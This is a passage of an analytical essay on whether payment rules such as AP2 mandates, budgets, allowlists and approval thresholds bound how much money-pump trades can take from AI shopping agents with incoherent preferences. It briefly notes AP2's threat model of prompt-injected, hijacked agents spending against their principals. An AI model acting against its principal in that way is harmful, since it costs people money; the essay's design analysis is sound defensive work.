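# Spending mandates, budget caps and approval rules as loss bounds for AI agents that transact

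## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some AI systems, called transacting agents, now shop, sell and negotiate with other people's money. The person or firm whose money an agent spends is its principal. Principals rarely let agents spend without restrictions. When Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT in June 2026, it promised spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). According to Financial Express in *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve a purchase before it goes through, and OpenAI plans to add user-set limits within which the agent could buy more freely. The business is still young, and DoorDash and Uber have had relatively few orders from agents.

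A mandate is a signed, machine-checkable statement of what the agent may buy or pay, and under what limits. A cap limits total spending, an allowlist names the permitted payees, and an approval threshold requires a human to confirm payments that exceed a set amount or meet a set condition. Software outside the AI model enforces these rules, so if they work, they apply whatever the model chooses.

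Card networks and AI companies adopted these rules to guard against fraud and overspending. The rules may also matter for an older and more abstract argument about what capable AI agents will be like. People who expect such agents to have consistent preferences often argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money to anyone who notices. If payment rules limit how much anyone can take, it is unclear how strong that argument remains.

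### A shopper that goes in circles

Suppose a principal gives an agent $150 to buy wireless headphones. Three models, A, B and C, cost $120 each. Between any two, the agent prefers the one that is better on at least two of three features: sound, battery life and comfort. C has the best sound, then B, then A. B has the best battery life, then A, then C. A is the most comfortable, then C, then B. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

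The agent buys A and has $30 left. The seller offers to exchange A for B for a $2 fee, and the agent accepts because B is better on sound and battery. It then pays $2 to exchange B for C, which is better on sound and comfort, and another $2 to exchange C for A, which is better on battery and comfort. It now owns the headphones it started with and has $24. Its preferences haven't changed, so the seller can repeat the same three trades, leaving the agent with A and $18. The two rounds have cost the principal $12 in fees for no gain, and three more would use up the rest of the budget.

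A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to where it started with less of something it values. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean. The candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000, pays the dean $20 to swap it for an assistant professorship at $6,000, another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, and a last $20 to get the full professorship back. The dean has gained $60 and can start the cycle again. The loss need not be money. In an example from the AI researcher Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting energy and also time, which a spending cap would not count.

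An obvious reply is that a clever agent would foresee the circle, and Gustafsson agrees for the simple version. If the shopping agent knows that there will be exactly three offers, it can reason backwards from the last one. It would pay to swap C for A at that offer, so taking C at the second offer means ending up with A and less money. It prefers B to that, so it stops at B.

But the seller can rearrange the offers. He first asks for $2 to leave the agent alone with A. If the agent refuses, he will offer C for A, and if it refuses again, he will offer B for A. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers B to A. Knowing this, it would accept the offer before, because it prefers C to B. Its first choice is therefore between C and keeping A with $2 less, and if it prefers A to C by more than $2, it pays. The agent has correctly anticipated the later offers and still paid to keep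 something it already had. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump and also constructs a longer version that takes over $1,000,000, provided that adding the same small sum to every option leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The longer version works only if the agent can spend that much, so a $150 mandate rules it out.

### Preference, coherence and expected utility

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) treats preference as a disposition, so preferring B to A means being disposed to choose B when both are on offer. This implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Gustafsson adds that an agent with a strict preference would always pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get what it prefers. Without that assumption, the seller could never collect a fee.

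Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. The headphone shopper's preferences are not transitive, so no set of scores for the models can match them. B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C, which would mean A scores higher than itself. Yudkowsky (2017) makes the same point with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He calls what the buyer who trades in a circle does a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the first pizza) does strictly better.

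Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this requirement even though it has to choose something. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. This is a gap in their preferences, not indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

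Most purchases also involve risk. Bales's example is a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, the bet's expected monetary value. Expected utility replaces pounds with utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces known chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act a, with s running over the possible states of the world,

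EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s),

where Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s and U is its utility function. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the act with the highest total.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Coherence means having preferences that can be represented this way. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in place of X, whatever the other prize is. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed.

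Any behaviour can be represented as maximizing some utility function, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out, if only one that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour. The headphone shopper, for example, might simply enjoy exchanges. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that coherence depends on what is going on inside the agent as well as on what it does. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The principal now pays $6 for a membership that no longer covers the mornings. If the assistant prefers better memberships and prefers its principal to have more money, but weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is losing by its own standards, even though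 an outsider could invent a taste that explains its choices. A payment log alone therefore cannot show whether a transacting agent is coherent, because that also depends on what the agent was trying to get.

### The argument under test

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

1. An agent with incoherent preferences can be exploited: someone can lead it through trades that leave it with less of something it values and more of nothing.
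2. Exploitation costs something, to the agent, its principal or its maker.
3. Costs drive selection: agents that bear them are corrected, redesigned or displaced.
4. So capable agents become coherent.

Omohundro gave an early version of this argument for AI in a 2008 talk. Among later critics, Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first step for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation is worth what an agent must give up for it. Even Yudkowsky, who defends the general idea, allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. The conclusion is therefore best read as a tendency for agents to become more coherent as they become more capable.

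Payment rules matter to this argument, though not to the philosophical argument it comes from. Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational. His argument needs only one possible money pump, and he says the odds of meeting one are irrelevant, so a spending cap does not affect his conclusion. But Thornley observes that writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict that sufficiently advanced agents *will* satisfy the axioms. Because this is a prediction about selection, it depends on how often agents meet exploiters and how much they lose.

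So the challenge is to the inference that incoherent agents will be selected against because incoherence costs them money. Suppose the headphone shopper's principal had capped fees at $4. The seller would get two swaps before the pump stopped, and the agent would be as incoherent as before. If $4 is too little for anyone to act on, incoherent agents may persist. None of the authors named so far frames the question in terms of payment rules, so applying their arguments to capped agents is an inference throughout.

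### Three routes for the pressure

Grace lists three main ways this argument could lead to more coherent agents: agents have an incentive to reform their own preferences; the processes that produce agents, whether deliberate design or selection for success, favor coherence; and coherent agents have some advantage in competition with incoherent ones. A process that makes coherent agents more common because incoherent ones lose is a selection pressure toward coherence. Grace concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two routes to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through. For agents with spending caps, there is some reason to think the routes differ.

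*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Grace) sets out four conditions that must hold before an agent reforms its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, be moved toward coherence by the possible loss, be able to alter its preferences, and face a realistic chance of loss large enough to give the problem priority. A cap makes the last condition less likely to hold, though how much less is uncertain. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would examine all its possible vulnerabilities, including those no rival has yet found, and remove them if that did not take too many resources. Such an agent might repair its preferences to prepare for situations where no cap applies. But if the repair takes substantial resources and the agent only ever spends small capped sums, Omohundro's proviso suggests that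 it would leave its preferences as they are.

Grace notes that makers and users who prefer money to nothing have much the same incentive to fix a wasteful assistant as the assistant itself does. A cap limits each principal's loss, but the maker of a popular agent faces the combined loss across all principals. If a million principals each lose $12 on headphones, the total loss is $12 million, and one change in training might prevent most of it. Payment rules can also give designers a reason not to fix the agent. Grace imagines a principal who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose agent buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. A price limit just under $13 would block the purchase, so designers could leave the agent's odd valuation uncorrected.

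A cap limits how far money pumps can set an incoherent agent behind its rivals in a given period. Whether that gap is enough to drive the agent out of the market depends on how thin the margins are and whether the losses recur. Omohundro pointed out that markets, like evolution, put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. If caps make a pump not worth running, the pressure from that source goes away, but a seller who can run it automatically against thousands of agents may be satisfied with $4 from each.

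Grace writes, "We don't know how strong such forces are", and the AI Impacts page says the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

### Bounded, small and stopped

A loss bound is the most that a principal can lose under a given set of rules over a stated period. Not every payment rule supplies one. For example, an approval threshold of $50 doesn't limit the total paid to a pump that charges $2 per use, because each fee is too small to require human approval. Adding a total budget of $150 limits the loss from these fees to $150.

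A spending cap limits losses, but whether that limit is small depends on the amount and on who is paying. A firm that lets an agent spend $2,000 a month on supplies has a loss bound of $24,000 a year, which few small firms would consider negligible.

The claim that selection has stopped is stronger still. It needs a premise about how the agent, its makers and its rivals respond to losses of that size, and payment rules don't supply one. The agent's maker may treat the $12 loss that each principal barely notices as its most urgent bug. Selection can also be weak without a cap. Grace mentions that humans remain stubbornly incoherent on the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years without a cap on their losses. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers fit no utility function. So an incoherent shopping agent that survives under a spending cap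 might have survived without it.

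## What spending mandates, caps, allowlists and approval rules say

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines its payment rules in enough detail to work out what they limit. Google announced this open protocol in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Version 0.2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes who takes part in a purchase and what each party must check. It can't establish whether a given company has built those checks properly.

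AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that it is infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. It therefore treats every AI model and agent in the system as a potential attacker, and calls for limits that hold even if the agent works against its principal. The designers had hijacked agents in mind, but a limit that stops a hijacked agent from spending $500 also stops a confused one.

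### Who checks a purchase

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds products, puts together the order and makes the purchase. The merchant provides the checkout, which is a signed record of the goods and the price. The credential provider, which might be a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and decides whether this agent may use it. The merchant's payment processor handles the payment. The trusted surface is a screen that all parties trust to show the user what the agent proposes and to collect the user's consent. One company can fill several or all of these roles.

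AP2 bars the trusted surface from using a large language model. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use one, but every check must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. A merchant's chatbot could bargain with the shopping agent, for example, but deterministic code must check whether $199 is within a $200 limit, so nothing the chatbot writes can change the result.

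### Open and closed mandates

AP2 splits authorization into two mandates. The agent shows the merchant a Checkout Mandate, which records what the agent may buy. It shows the credential provider a Payment Mandate, which authorizes the payment and which the provider may share with the card network. Both mandates refer to the same order by a hash, a short digital fingerprint, so a thief can't use a Payment Mandate for one order to pay for another.

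Either mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase at a specific price. An open mandate lists constraints that a future purchase must meet. It also names the agent's cryptographic key, so only that agent can turn it into a closed mandate.

When the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
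2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The user reads them there and approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The agent gives the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
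6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and then the processor and the merchant each send a signed receipt.

The human-not-present flow suits errands such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, an example from AP2. The user approves open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves the agent to shop alone. Once a merchant has signed a checkout, the agent picks the open mandates that seem to cover it, drafts matching closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates together and checks that the closed one meets every constraint in the open one. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandates, and the payment proceeds as before.

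In AP2's sample data, a user authorizes the purchase of one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one named merchant for at most $200, under mandates that expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs closed mandates for exactly that purchase.

The order of these steps gives the principal some protection against a seller who wants to charge as much as the limit allows. The merchant signs the price before it sees any mandate, and the spending limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment side. Still, the agent knows the limit and might reveal it while bargaining, and a merchant that processes its own payments could see it after the first purchase.

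The agent drafts the mandates, including the limits on its own spending. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back to the user what it thinks it should buy and to get the user's approval. But if the user asks for a $200 limit, the agent writes $2,000, and the user approves without noticing the error, the loss bound is $2,000.

Version 0.2 has no constraint that means "ask me about anything over $50". The nearest equivalent is the "unresolved constraint" error, which the merchant or the credential provider can return when a purchase doesn't clearly fit the open mandates. The user is then brought back to approve the closed mandates in person. A spending limit can therefore work as an approval threshold, above which a person decides whether the agent can buy. The limit caps only what the agent can spend without that approval, so a principal who keeps approving exceptions can lose more.

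### How each constraint works

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines each constraint and a test for it. An amount range sets a maximum and, optionally, a minimum for a single payment, which must fall within the range and be in the right currency. An allowed-payees constraint is an allowlist that must include the payee. An execution-date constraint sets the earliest and latest dates for a payment. Mandates can also have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest one that still lets the agent finish its task.

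Agent recurrence lets the agent use one mandate repeatedly. The user chooses a frequency, from daily to annually or on demand, and may set a maximum number of payments. In AP2's example, the agent can make one payment a month, up to twelve times. The verifier needs the time of the mandate's last use and the number of uses so far.

A budget limits the total across these repeated payments. If the agent has already made payments a₁, …, aₖ under a mandate with budget B, a new payment x passes only if

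a₁ + … + aₖ + x ≤ B.

With AP2's sample budget of $1,000 and $940 already spent, a $60 payment passes and a $61 payment fails. After each approval, the verifier must add the new payment to the total. The definition has no step for subtracting refunds. Read literally, it limits total payments before refunds, so an agent that returns $300 worth of goods has no more left to spend than before.

The budget and the maximum number of payments are both optional. If a principal allows on-demand payments of up to $20 each and sets neither, the total has no limit. A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed, so a budget doesn't lapse when the verifier's software is too old to read it.

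The Checkout Mandate adds a constraint on the goods. Each entry in the user's list gives one or more acceptable items and a quantity, and the cart must match those quantities exactly. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does a cart with no socks. This constraint prevents a merchant from adding an extra item, but not from overcharging for the right one.

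These rules would stop the headphone seller before the first exchange. Suppose the principal signs open mandates for one pair of headphones, model A, B or C, for at most $150, with no recurrence. The agent buys A for $120. Exchanging A for B at a $2 fee would be a second checkout, and the agent has already used its mandate, so the circle of trades never begins. The seller could still charge $150 for the $120 headphones. If the principal instead allows repeated payments within a budget, as an assistant that shops regularly would need, the trades can begin and the budget limits how long they go on.

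AP2 also has a small inconsistency in its units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, and the $200 limit in the sneaker sample appears as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50 for US dollars, which can't be a count of whole cents. The budget's maximum is defined only as "a number", and its example is 1000.00. If one company writes a $1,000 budget in cents and another reads the figure as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000. Developers would probably catch this in testing, but a cap can't bound losses unless verifiers read it the same way.

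### Who keeps the running total

A verifier can check an amount, payee or date from the mandates alone, but it also needs a reliable record of every earlier payment to check a budget. AP2 requires someone to track total spending but doesn't assign the job to one party. The credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network must both check the constraints. One of AP2's sample mandates allows payment by card or through UPI, an Indian payment system. If different providers handle the two, each may see only its own share of the spending, and an agent could spend the same budget twice.

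EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications behind card payments, released a draft framework for agent payments in 2026 and took comments until 30 September. It describes a similar difficulty, that cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may depend on a record of the customer's intent that persists across several companies. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates this with a series of $70 purchases. The first three may each comply with the customer's mandate, but a fourth could break the monthly limit even though the card credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services", where authorized companies could register, look up and update a customer's instructions. The framework may or may not lead to a specification.

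A mandate meant for a single purchase needs a record too, because an agent might try to use it at two shops at once. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This duty falls on the agent's side, and AP2 suggests that deterministic code there could inspect each mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If they don't, a principal who expects to lose at most $200 is relying on software run by the agent's provider to enforce that limit.

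AP2's documentation states that even if the agent makes a poor choice, enforcement keeps the worst-case impacts "strictly bounded". For money, this holds if the mandate limits the total or permits only one payment, someone keeps an accurate count, and the verifiers perform their checks. The bound applies to each mandate separately, because version 0.2 has no constraint that adds up spending across all the mandates a person has signed. Ten mandates with budgets of $100 each therefore allow $1,000 in spending. AP2 does recommend that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, which would at least let users add up the budgets themselves.

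### What is in use and what is still on paper

AP2 is published, with working code samples, but it isn't yet a FIDO standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how users define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence of that consent. Google is handing over ownership of AP2, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the working group on payments. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the FIDO Alliance calls the two contributions a foundation that it will evaluate and develop further, so the constraints described above may change.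 By November 2026 the Alliance had apparently published no specification based on AP2 or Verifiable Intent.

The clearest example of a spending limit outside AP2 is Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026 for businesses whose agents buy from other machines and online services. A business issues credentials to its agent and defines permitted purchases and spending limits, which the system enforces when the agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard and Antom, a payment company, completed a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. They also completed a live consumer purchase, in which an agent bought coffee on instructions the customer had given in advance.

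Mastercard's consumer product, Agent Pay, is further along, and Shopify's Shop Pay already uses it, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard's chief executive still describes the market as in its "early days". Shop Pay uses Agent Pay to protect card credentials and replaces card numbers with tokens. This keeps a thief from stealing the card number, but it doesn't by itself limit how much an agent with a valid token can spend.

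After connecting its network to ChatGPT, Visa extended its Agentic Ready program to merchants and payment processors on 18 November, with more than 140 participants at launch. They are testing whether their systems can recognize, authenticate and process purchases by agents. A network can apply special limits to agents' purchases only after all three steps work. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, a few days later.

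American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October 2026 and had no live integrations at that point, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, go into a record that the customer authenticates and approves. The system issues an identifier and a token for that record, and the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential to use in place of the card number. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the approved instructions set the scope of the credential, and the card issuer sees them before the agent buys anything. AP2 also requires a check before the agent can get a payment token, so the two designs place the control at about the same point.

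American Express also plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agent error, but claims may fail if the customer's request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" product. These controls can compare a price with a budget, but they can't test whether a product is the "best". The headphone shopper is inconsistent only in how it judges which model is better, so every one of its swaps could meet a rule about price, payee and product.

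ChatGPT Wallet still relies on the user's approval, but asking about every purchase may not work for long. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned at a 2026 FIDO conference against policies that lead to "consent exhaustion". He also said that standards are normally much more mature when his institute starts this kind of work.

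### Thresholds set by law

Some approval thresholds come from regulators. In the European Union, a bank or other payment provider normally has to verify an online payment with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets the provider skip this check for payments of up to €30, within one of two limits that the provider chooses. The payments since the last verification can either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

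When a seller charges €2 at a time, a provider that counts payments asks the customer to verify after about five, while one that adds up the amounts lets about fifty through first. Verification resets the tally in both cases, so the rule limits how much can leave the account between two checks but doesn't cap total spending.

Under India's rule for recurring payments, the customer verifies the arrangement when setting it up, and later charges of up to ₹15,000 can go through without further verification. In December 2023 the Reserve Bank of India raised this threshold to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The card issuer has to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each charge, which gives an attentive customer time to stop it. The threshold applies to each charge separately, so twelve monthly charges of just under ₹15,000 come to nearly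 ₹180,000.

Regulators wrote both rules for people who pay or set up payments themselves. How they apply when an agent starts the payment may depend on whether the law treats the agent's action as the customer's own.

### What each rule limits

| Rule | What it bounds | What it leaves unbounded | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount range (AP2) | The size of one payment | The number of payments | Credential provider and any card network involved |
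| Budget (AP2) | The total paid under one mandate | Spending under other mandates | The same parties, if they share an accurate running total |
| Agent recurrence (AP2) | How often the agent can pay and, if the user sets a maximum, how many times | The amount of each payment | The same parties, using a record of earlier payments |
| Allowed payees (AP2) | Who can receive money | How much a permitted payee can take | Credential provider and any card network involved |
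| Execution date and expiry (AP2) | The period in which the agent can pay | The amount paid within that period | The parties that verify the mandate |
| List of items (AP2) | Which goods the agent can buy, and how many | The price | Merchant |
| Approval of each purchase (AP2 with the user present, ChatGPT Wallet) | Purchases the user would refuse | Anything the user approves, including by mistake | The user; in AP2, the verifiers also check the signature |
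| Business spending limits (Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines) | What the agent can spend, within limits the business chooses | Poor purchases within those limits | Mastercard's system, at the point of payment |
| EU low-value exemption | The amount or number of small payments between two verifications | Total spending over time | The customer's payment provider |
| India's recurring-payment threshold | The size of a charge that needs no new verification | The total of smaller charges | The card issuer |

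## How much a money pump can take under a cap, and what incentive is left

AP2's designers say that enforcement bounds the worst case, but they don't calculate the bound for an agent that trades in circles, and the philosophers who write about money pumps don't seem to have either. The derivation below is therefore new arithmetic based on AP2's definitions, and no one has independently checked it.

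### From payment rules to a loss bound

If a mandate limits each payment to m and sets no other limit, n payments can cost n × m, and nothing limits n.

Adding a maximum number of payments bounds the loss, though AP2's wording leaves the bound uncertain by one payment. The test passes if the maximum is at least "the current occurrences", and AP2 doesn't specify whether those include the payment under review. A verifier that counts only earlier payments would allow a thirteenth payment under a limit of twelve.

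A total budget B works however many payments there are. Suppose the agent makes payments a₁, …, aₙ under one mandate, and let v be what the principal has to show for them at the end, counting both goods and refunds. The principal's loss is

a₁ + … + aₙ − v.

The budget test keeps the sum of the payments at or below B. The value v can't be negative if the principal can throw away anything unwanted. So the loss is at most B, whatever trades the seller proposes. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so the bound is the same for a coherent agent, an incoherent one and a hijacked one.

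This limit on losses depends on the verifiers keeping an accurate total and on the agent trading away only what it bought under the mandate. If the agent can also sell a camera the principal already owned, a money pump can take the camera, and the loss won't count against the budget because no money has left the account.

AP2's budget covers the whole life of a mandate and doesn't refill each month. A principal who wants the agent to have $1,000 every month has to sign a new mandate for each month. If k mandates run side by side and the principal replaces all of them in each of t periods, the bound becomes

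k × t × B.

Three mandates of $100 each, replaced monthly, allow a loss of up to $3,600 a year. Replacing a mandate at least gives the principal a chance to check the account before signing again.

B is an upper bound on the loss, and the likely loss may be far lower. The headphone shopper, for example, can lose at most $30 of its $150 budget in swap fees, because it has spent the other $120 on headphones that its principal wanted.

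### Gross and net spending

How much of a budget a pump can take also depends on what the budget counts. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget repeatedly buys an item for $100 and resells it for $98. Each round costs the principal $2 but uses up $100 of the budget if the budget counts gross purchases. After ten rounds, the budget is gone and the principal has lost $20. If the seller instead charges only a $2 fee to swap one item for another, the agent can make 500 swaps and lose the whole $1,000.

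If an agent loses ℓ and uses up g of its budget B in each round, the pump can take about B × ℓ/g. The fraction ℓ/g is 2/100 for the resale and 2/2 for the fee.

AP2's budget counts gross purchases, and its payment receipt has no refund field. This makes the loss bound much tighter than B for an agent that buys and resells. But returned purchases also use up a shopper's budget, so companies that implement AP2 may want to credit refunds to it.

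The bound would be considerably looser if the verifier subtracted from the spending total the $98 the agent gets back on each $100 purchase. The agent could then start a new purchase whenever its net loss so far was $900 or less, which allows 451 rounds and a loss of $902. That is about 45 times the loss without the credit, with the same preferences, seller and $1,000 budget.

AP2's optional minimum payment protects somewhat against small fees. If a principal sets it at $10, as in AP2's example, a $2 fee fails the check. To collect the $2, the seller would have to bill the swap as a new $122 purchase and refund $120 for the returned pair. If the cap counts gross spending, that uses $122 of the budget. The minimum wouldn't stop a seller whose victim will pay $10 a swap, and AP2 doesn't suggest using it this way.

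### Why checking each trade misses the circle

An allowlist checks who gets the money, and an approval threshold usually checks how much. Neither can detect a cycle of swaps, because each swap in it is reasonable for some buyer. A coherent buyer who likes B best would pay $2 to exchange A for B. Another coherent buyer would pay to exchange B for C, and a third would pay to exchange C for A. A rule that checks one swap at a time can't distinguish these three buyers from one agent making all three swaps in turn, so if it blocks the agent, it also blocks at least one of the buyers.

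Detecting a circular series of trades requires a record of what the agent owned before. Harris's plain-language summary of Bales's paper gives an example in which an agent pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back. A rule against buying back anything the agent has just given up would catch this, but it would also catch a customer who tried the orange and sensibly changed their mind.

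AP2's budget and recurrence checks record only the amounts, times and number of past payments. To protect the user's privacy, the parties on the payment side receive by default a hash of the order instead of the list of goods, and each merchant sees only its own orders. If three permitted merchants each handle one swap, none of them can see that the swaps form a circle. The payment and merchant records can be joined in a dispute, but only after the money has gone.

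The agent's side has the fullest record, because the agent stores each mandate with its receipt after a successful purchase. The agent's provider could add ordinary code that checks for circular trades before the agent signs. AP2 doesn't require such a check, though it does say it's important to notify users of what an agent does in their absence. Three notices about headphones within a few minutes might prompt a user to look.

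### What a cap does to the incentive

Let L be what a principal would lose over the life of a mandate if there were no cap. With a budget B, the loss becomes

min(L, B),

meaning whichever of the two is smaller. If a change to the agent reduces L to L′, the principal saves min(L, B) − min(L′, B). The table works this out for a budget of $100.

| Loss without a cap, before and after the change | Saving with no cap | Saving with a $100 cap |
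|---|---|---|
| $60 to $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $500 to $300 | $200 | $0 |
| $500 to $80 | $420 | $20 |
| $500 to $0 | $500 | $100 |

The cap doesn't change the incentive to improve the agent when L is below it, but when L is above it, small improvements are worth nothing. A complete fix is still worth $100, so the cap weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to fix a badly exploitable agent. If developers make many small changes and keep those that reduce measured losses, they'll see no benefit from any change until L falls below the cap.

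A patient seller can push L above the cap. Suppose the headphone seller proposes one swap a minute and the mandate lasts an hour. Without a cap the agent would pay $120 in fees, but it has only $30 left in its budget, which runs out after fifteen minutes. If the agent were changed to accept only half of the swaps, it would still lose $30, over thirty minutes instead of fifteen. But if the mandate expired after ten minutes, the agent would lose $20, and the same change would save $10. Short expiry times therefore reduce losses and keep them below the cap, where accepting fewer swaps saves money.

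Principals will differ in how much they lose. If a change would reduce everyone's uncapped loss by the same small amount, only principals whose losses are below their caps will actually lose less. When nine in ten are below their caps, the change is worth about nine tenths of what it would be worth with no caps.

### One provider, a million small losses

A principal who loses $20 will not spend more than $20 worth of effort to prevent it. A company that provides the same agent to many people faces a different calculation. Suppose it has N users and bears a share s of their losses, through refunds, legal liability or lost business. If a fix costs C and reduces each user's loss by Δ, it pays when

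N × s × Δ > C,

where Δ is the saving after the cap, min(L, B) − min(L′, B).

If a million users each lose $20, the gross amount the resale pump takes from a $1,000 budget, they lose $20 million in total. A provider that bears all of this loss should pay up to $20 million for a complete fix, and one that bears a tenth should pay up to $2 million. A complete fix that costs $500,000 saves money for any provider that bears more than 2.5% of the losses. A provider that bears none has no financial reason to fix anything.

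Suppose each of these users would have lost $200 if a $20 cap hadn't stopped the pump. Without caps, a complete fix would be worth $200 million × s. The caps reduce that value by 90%, to $20 million × s, which is still a large incentive for a provider with even a modest share.

### When the money runs out before the job is done

The formula so far leaves out a cost. A pump that drains the budget also prevents the agent from doing what the principal wanted.

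Suppose an agent has $150 for the week's groceries. The order costs $120 and is worth $160 to the household, so buying it gains the household $40. Before checkout, the agent pays $2 fees for pointless changes to the order. After fifteen fees it has $120 left and can still buy the food. After the sixteenth it has $118 and can't. That last fee costs the household $42, which is the $2 fee plus the $40 gain it loses, but the payment record shows only the $2.

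If the unfinished task would have been worth V more than its price, the principal can lose at most B + V. For example, a firm whose agent runs out of money for a spare part may lose far more from an idle machine than the agent's whole budget. So the incentive above the cap isn't flat, because a change that leaves enough money for the task recovers V.

When the budget runs out, a principal who still needs the groceries will probably authorize more money, whether the error response in AP2 brings them back or simply ends the attempt. If they sign a second $150 mandate without finding out where the first $150 went, the bound on payments rises to $300. But a missing delivery is much easier to notice than a series of $2 fees, and complaints about it may reach the provider sooner.

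### Bales's argument

So far the calculation has relied on the assumption that fixing an exploitable agent means making it coherent. Bales argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility, and he doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation completely. Both arguments are about AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, so applying them to shopping agents is an inference.

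The first argument concerns continuity, the requirement that a small enough chance of a bad outcome can be outweighed. According to Bales, no one has found a money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose a shopping agent can buy genuine headphones for $100 from a discount shop (A), buy them for $120 from its usual shop (B), or end up with a counterfeit pair (C). It prefers A to B and B to C, but it also prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of a counterfeit.

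The agent would also prefer A minus a penny to B. It prefers B to every gamble between A and C, so if its preferences are transitive, it also prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove any chance of a counterfeit, whether that chance is 10% or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The agent may be overpaying, but it gets something for its penny each time, and no one has led it to a guaranteed loss.

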